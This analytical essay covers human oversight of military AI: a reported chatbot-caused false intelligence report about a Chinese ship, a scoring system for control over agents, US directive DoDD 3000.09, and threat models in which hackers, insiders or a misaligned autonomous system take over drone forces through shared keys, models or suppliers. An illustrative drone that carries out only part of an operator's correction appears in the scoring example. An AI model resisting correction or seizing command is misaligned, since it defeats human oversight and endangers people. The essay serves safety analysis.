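More approvals also mean less attention for each one. An operator who needs three minutes to examine a proposed strike can handle 20 an hour. If the software proposes 60 an hour, the operator can either let most of them wait or spend one minute on each. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong, and a careful operator catches 80% of the errors but a hurried one only 10%. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 bad strikes would get past the careful operator and 45 past the hurried one, although a person would have approved every strike in both cases.

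#### The false report about a Chinese ship

Besides time, false intelligence is also a problem. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

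The report came from a Special Operations Command analyst who had given a chatbot secret signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

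All these details come from CNN's anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and other outlets repeat them without independent confirmation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

If the account is right, people were in the loop throughout. The analyst, the readers of the report and the officers planning the operation could each have stopped it, but they were not independent safeguards, because they all relied on the same false identification. The second use of AI probably made this worse. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says officials treated the document as regular intelligence. The document's polish and standard format gave them little reason to ask where its main claim came from.

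A fixed rule could have helped here, and enforcing it would require no knowledge of nuclear components. Software could block a report from distribution until the report lists the source of each claim and any use of AI, and a second analyst has compared the main claim with the original documents. Officials familiar with the military's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

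### Can anyone measure human control?

The ship case involved a chatbot that answered an analyst's requests. Agentic systems pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would work for agentic systems. It identifies eight assumptions behind these practices, including that the system in service is the same as the one tested. An agent that keeps a memory can differ from the tested version within a week, even if nobody updates it.

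The study concludes that testers cannot currently support a broad claim that an agentic system is safe, but might support narrower claims as the methods mature. Testers could define a limited set of missions, judge the whole sequence of steps instead of only the final answer, enforce some limits while the system runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Where evidence is missing, approval to use the system could have an expiry date. The study's data concern testing methods, and it reports no trials of a command system. It also leaves open how to show that a person can supervise such a system, because that would require experiments with operators and a stable baseline for the system's own performance.

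*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring control directly with a Control Quality Score, which is the lowest of six measures, each from 0 to 1. The measures include how fully agents carry out a correction, how far their beliefs differ from the operator's, and how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions. As the score falls, software outside the agents restricts what they may do. Below 0.6, for instance, they may take only reversible actions.

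Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones at a river crossing. The numbers are invented for the example, not experimental results.

| Minute | Event | Score | Lowest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Response to corrections |
| 23 | An enemy feeds the drones false sensor data | 0.64 | Agreement with the operator's beliefs |
| 28 | One drone carries out only 40% of a correction | 0.58 | Agreement with the operator's beliefs |
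| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.71 | Budget for irreversible actions |
| 45 | The drones report their status on schedule | 0.86 | Not stated |

Even in this example, the score depends heavily on the scoring rules. At minutes 0 and 33, a drone's response to corrections is scored as the share it carries out, so carrying out 88% of a correction scores 0.88. At minute 28, carrying out 40% scores 0.67, apparently because Sahoo divides it by a pass mark of 0.6. Without that division, the whole score would have fallen to 0.40, the edge of the level at which every action needs explicit authorisation. The recovery at minute 45 is also puzzling. The budget for irreversible actions can only run down, so the score could not rise from 0.71 to 0.86 unless the commander roughly doubled the budget.

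These faults are fixable. A harder problem is that the score measures only whether people control the agents, and people in control can still be wrong. If an operator and an agent both believe the same false report, their beliefs agree perfectly, so the people preparing to board the Chinese ship could have had a high score.

### What American policy requires

The main U.S. policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A drone with orders to attack any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because the operator has named only a type of target.

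The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer. Other requirements are more concrete:

- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input.
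- Developers must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.
- Operators must be able to see its status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new review, which would matter for a weapon that engineers retrain often.

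The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided the systems target only equipment, not people. A system like Patriot would probably be exempt, even though such attacks leave operators the least time to correct a mistake. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

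The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it would not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive would then cover targeting software, but perhaps still not a general chatbot that an analyst uses to write a report.

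#### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing over the new definitions. The deadline passed on September 3 with no report that a new version had been published, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

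The memorandum also affects who may control a supervisor. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on or prevent them from using it. A supplier could still build in a check that blocks unlawful strikes, but the government would have to control it.

Targeting doctrine is changing. According to the Bloomberg report, a version approved in April describes people initiating actions as current practice and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The difference between approving and monitoring is greatest when the person does nothing. A distracted operator or a broken radio link prevents an attack that needs approval, but an attack that the operator is only monitoring goes ahead.

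British policy is similar but less detailed about who must approve a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. Both countries therefore allow a commander to exercise judgement before the weapon finds a particular target.

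## Can the command of many machines have a single point of failure?

A commander who can set one weapon's limits in advance can set them for hundreds of weapons at once. Even if each weapon has its own sensors, supervisor and backup controller, they may all depend on one command key, AI model, update service or radio network. A fault in that shared part can affect the whole force, however well engineers have protected each machine.

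The US Navy had a mild failure of this kind during a test off California in August 2025. A global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute considers the risk worth taking because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. That is reasonable for an outage, in which operators only lose contact with their machines. But if an attacker took over a shared system, the machines might follow the attacker's orders.

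### From soldiers who can refuse to machines that obey

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, explains how this danger could grow. It starts with how armies pass on orders. Officers at each level work out the details for the level below, so an order to take an island becomes orders to steer particular ships and attack particular targets.

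A military chain of command depends on obedience, but the people in it can also question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is manifestly unlawful. Torges calls this independence a safety valve, because an illegal order from a corrupt commander does not automatically reach the whole force.

Automation can remove the people who could refuse an order in several stages. First, drones that follow a crewed fighter replace human wingmen who could have refused. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that the U.S. Air Force had already demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight. Next, software takes a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and decides what each drone should do. More software could then command those groups of drones, until one person controls a force in which nobody else can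 refuse.

The risk rises well before that point. To turn half of a 1,000-machine force, an attacker has to win over or deceive 500 people if each machine has its own operator, 50 if each operator controls ten machines, and five if each controls 100.

Torges describes three possible sources of a takeover: an outside hacker, an insider who wants to stage a coup, and an autonomous system that makes a catastrophic mistake or pursues goals its owners did not intend. Militaries may concentrate control over their machines without choosing to, because machines don't tire and a country whose rival automates may feel forced to do the same.

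Torges probably overestimates how well soldiers' independent judgement protects against illegal orders today. Torges writes that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe because of this judgement, but soldiers have often obeyed criminal orders and joined coups. Even so, coup planners cannot be sure which soldiers will refuse, and obedient machines would remove that uncertainty.

No air force is close to the extreme case yet. The U.S. Air Force plans to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade, according to its announcement *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. But it has not proposed putting them all under one commander's direct control.

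### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons have long given a few people control of overwhelming force. Their command systems must ensure that authorised orders work and prevent unauthorised or accidental launches, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) explains. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from these systems.

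Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. A commander could sign each order with a secret digital key, and every drone would check the signature before obeying. Each order also needs a serial number or expiry time so that drones can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again later. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so engineers must also protect the key and the computers that use it.

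Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can reach. It requires that the separate parts not share a weakness, such as a software flaw.

Soundness of command is a check on genuine orders. One method requires a second person's approval before the force can act. Another lets people or machines lower in the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds, such as illegality.

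The table applies these safeguards to Torges' three threats.

| Threat | Integrity of command | Containment | Soundness of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker sends false orders | Drones reject orders without a valid signature | Limits how many drones the hacker can reach | A second approver may notice |
| An insider misuses real authority | No help, because the orders are genuine | Helps only if the insider commands part of the force | The main protection |
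| An autonomous system issues harmful orders | Helps if each order must carry a person's signature | Limits how many drones the system commands | People or machines below it can refuse |

Torges expects commanders to support integrity and containment, which protect their control. Soundness restricts what commanders can do and usually requires their agreement to introduce. American nuclear command fits this pattern. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, doctrine gives the President authority over nuclear operations. No second official has to agree to a launch order.

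Commanders have some reason to accept a second approver, who could stop an order sent with a stolen key or based on a false report. But a second approver matters most when a commander plans to misuse the force, and such a commander is the least likely to accept one. A legislature or court may therefore have to require one.

### One authority or ten groups?

Suppose a single authority commands 1,000 drones, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of gaining control of it. The alternative is to divide the drones into ten groups of 100, each with its own key, software and commanding officer, and each with the same 1% annual risk. The table treats every drone in a compromised group as lost.

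| Arrangement | Chance of losing any drones in a year | Chance of losing at least 500 | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 1% | 1% | 10 drones |
| Ten groups with no shared weakness | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 10 drones |
| Ten groups that share a tenth of their risk | 8.7% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 drones |

Dividing the force makes small losses much more common and very large ones much rarer, but it does not reduce the average loss. The division is worthwhile if the remaining 900 drones can contain the 100 that the attacker controls. As with the safeguards on a single aircraft, a shared cause of failure soon limits the benefit. If all ten groups install updates from the same server, an attacker who controls that server can take over every group without stealing ten keys.

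A group of 100 may still be too large. According to *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, coups have historically succeeded with very few military resources as long as other forces did not block them. A hundred armed drones near a capital could be more dangerous than 500 at a distant base, so planners also have to consider where each group is and what it carries.

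Different people also have to hold the keys. If one headquarters holds all ten, an insider there can still command the whole force, whereas if ten officers hold one each, the insider has to persuade or deceive several of them. Each officer can then also refuse an order from the top, so this arrangement restricts the senior commander too, who may resist it for the same reason they may resist needing a second approver.

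#### What the division costs

Machines split into ten groups are harder to use together. If each group's command link works 99% of the time, an operation that needs all ten groups can start on time in only about 90% of cases. A reconnaissance drone in one group may also find a target for an armed drone in another. Engineers can connect the two groups to share the target's location, but an attacker might use the same connection to move between them.

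Maintenance also increases, because ten teams have to protect ten keys and an urgent software fix may need ten versions. If the same security staff have to cover all ten groups and the yearly risk to each rises from 1% to 3%, the average loss triples to 30 drones. The chance of losing at least 500 would still be about one in 185,000, provided the groups share no weakness.

### Dependence on one model supplier

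A supplier can affect a whole force without attacking it. In early 2026, the Pentagon treated the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on how its models could be used, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the dispute to show how a company can influence military decisions without formal authority.

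They describe five ways this can happen, none of which requires bad intentions. A supplier can build restrictions into a model, change its behaviour in an update, or withdraw access. It may also be the only party able to explain why the model refused a request. Over time, users may come to treat the product's limits as normal.

Their proposal, dated March 2026, keeps commercial models but makes them replaceable. The state owns everything around the model, and work passes through the system in six steps:

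1. The system records where its data came from and how reliable the source is.
2. One or more models analyse the data and return results in a common format. They cannot issue commands.
3. State-owned software chooses which model to use and switches to a fallback if that model is unavailable.
4. Separate state-owned rules decide whether the result is acceptable and whether a person must review it.
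5. An authorised person approves any action with serious consequences.
6. A log records the model version, the rules applied and each human intervention, so that operators can investigate errors and roll back to an earlier version.

Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A plan that halts the mission when the model is unavailable may be safe, but they consider it too fragile for military use.

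Nobody has reported a test of this design. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and withhold the internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders could test only a version they built themselves. The closest evidence is the February flight in which Anduril's YFQ-44A switched between two companies' autonomy software. But that was a planned switch on one aircraft with both programs ready to run, and it did not test the authorisation layer, a rollback or the sudden loss of a supplier.

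Rollback also helps only after someone notices a problem. If a faulty update reaches 1,000 drones overnight and causes errors the next morning, the old version arrives too late for that day's missions. Sending the update to 100 drones first would limit the damage. Engineers must also protect the rollback function, because an attacker could use it to reinstall an old version with a known security flaw.

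#### Replaceable does not mean diverse

The U.S. Air Force can buy mission-software licences from any of six companies over six years, and it plans to choose one primary supplier for the first group of Collaborative Combat Aircraft by summer 2027. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, says the common architecture keeps the service from depending on a single vendor, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The architecture does let the Air Force change suppliers, but if most of the fleet runs the primary supplier's software on a given day, one flaw could still affect most of the fleet.

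An article in Small Wars Journal compares a shared AI model with the Patriot missile that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. It places the Patriot failure in a single battery, whereas an error in the model would recur wherever the model ran. The general point is sound, but the second Patriot shooting weakens the example, and conventional software can also spread an error across a force.

State ownership can also remove a useful check, because a supplier's refusal to allow some uses is one of the few limits that a commander cannot override by order. Wei and Shu treat such restrictions as a threat to the state's authority, while in Torges' terms they could contribute to soundness of command. A private company is a poor choice to provide this check because voters did not elect it and it may change its policy for commercial reasons. But if the government removes the company's restrictions and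 puts all the controls under one headquarters, it moves the single point of failure from the supplier to the headquarters. Another public body would then have to provide the missing check.

### Refusal and delay

Any safeguard against bad orders can also block good ones. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear planners distinguish positive control, which lets weapons work when the proper authority orders their use, from negative control, which prevents their use otherwise. Giving drones the ability to refuse orders strengthens negative control but weakens positive control.

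The grounds for refusal are hard to write down. Shulkitas (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Refusal* that American officers have a clear rule to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for some harder constitutional cases. In *How Far Should Military Obedience Go?*, Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, describes another unclear case, in which government lawyers approve a mission whose legality remains in doubt. Huber wants troops to have accurate facts and honest legal advice so that they can recognise an unlawful order. A drone would need the same information, and the people giving the order might control what the drone receives.

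Refusal software also lacks the variety of human judgement. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing a criminal order. If they decide separately, about 100 will refuse. If 1,000 drones run the same refusal program on the same information, either all will refuse or none will. A mistaken refusal could therefore stop the whole force during a lawful defence, and an enemy who understood the program might try to trigger one.

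A narrow rule based on location would be easier to defend. For example, drones could refuse to release weapons over their own country unless a separate civilian authority had also signed the order. A drone can check its position and two signatures without interpreting the law, and the rule would obstruct a coup. But it would not stop an unlawful attack abroad, and a false satellite position could defeat it.

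Requiring several approvals takes time, but how much depends on how many approvers can stand in for one another. Suppose each approver has a 95% chance of being available in time and a 1% chance of being compromised. The figures below assume that approvers are independent and that honest ones approve every lawful order and reject every unlawful one.

| Approvals needed | Lawful order goes out in time | Compromised approvers can send an order |
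|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 1% |
| Both of two people | 90% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 99% | 0.03% |

Requiring approval from any two of three people is more secure and more dependable than relying on one person, but it takes longer, which matters when missiles are minutes away. Commanders could approve limited self-defence in advance and require two approvals for larger steps, such as sending more than one group into a new area. The three approvers also need separate sources of information, or one false report could persuade them all.

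### How much diversity is worth paying for?

Containing a failure with separate software usually takes much more testing than containing it with separate keys. At the earlier figure of 3,000 test hours for each learned component, ten different components would need 30,000 hours, or five years of flying with 20 jets. If the force tested each version less, it might replace one well-understood program with ten poorly understood ones.

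Ten groups of drones could have separate keys but share three kinds of software, which would reduce testing to 9,000 hours, or 18 months. A stolen key would expose 100 drones, and a flaw in one program would affect up to 400. The other 600 could have the same flaw, because AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Planners would have to test the programs on the same difficult cases before assuming that they fail independently.
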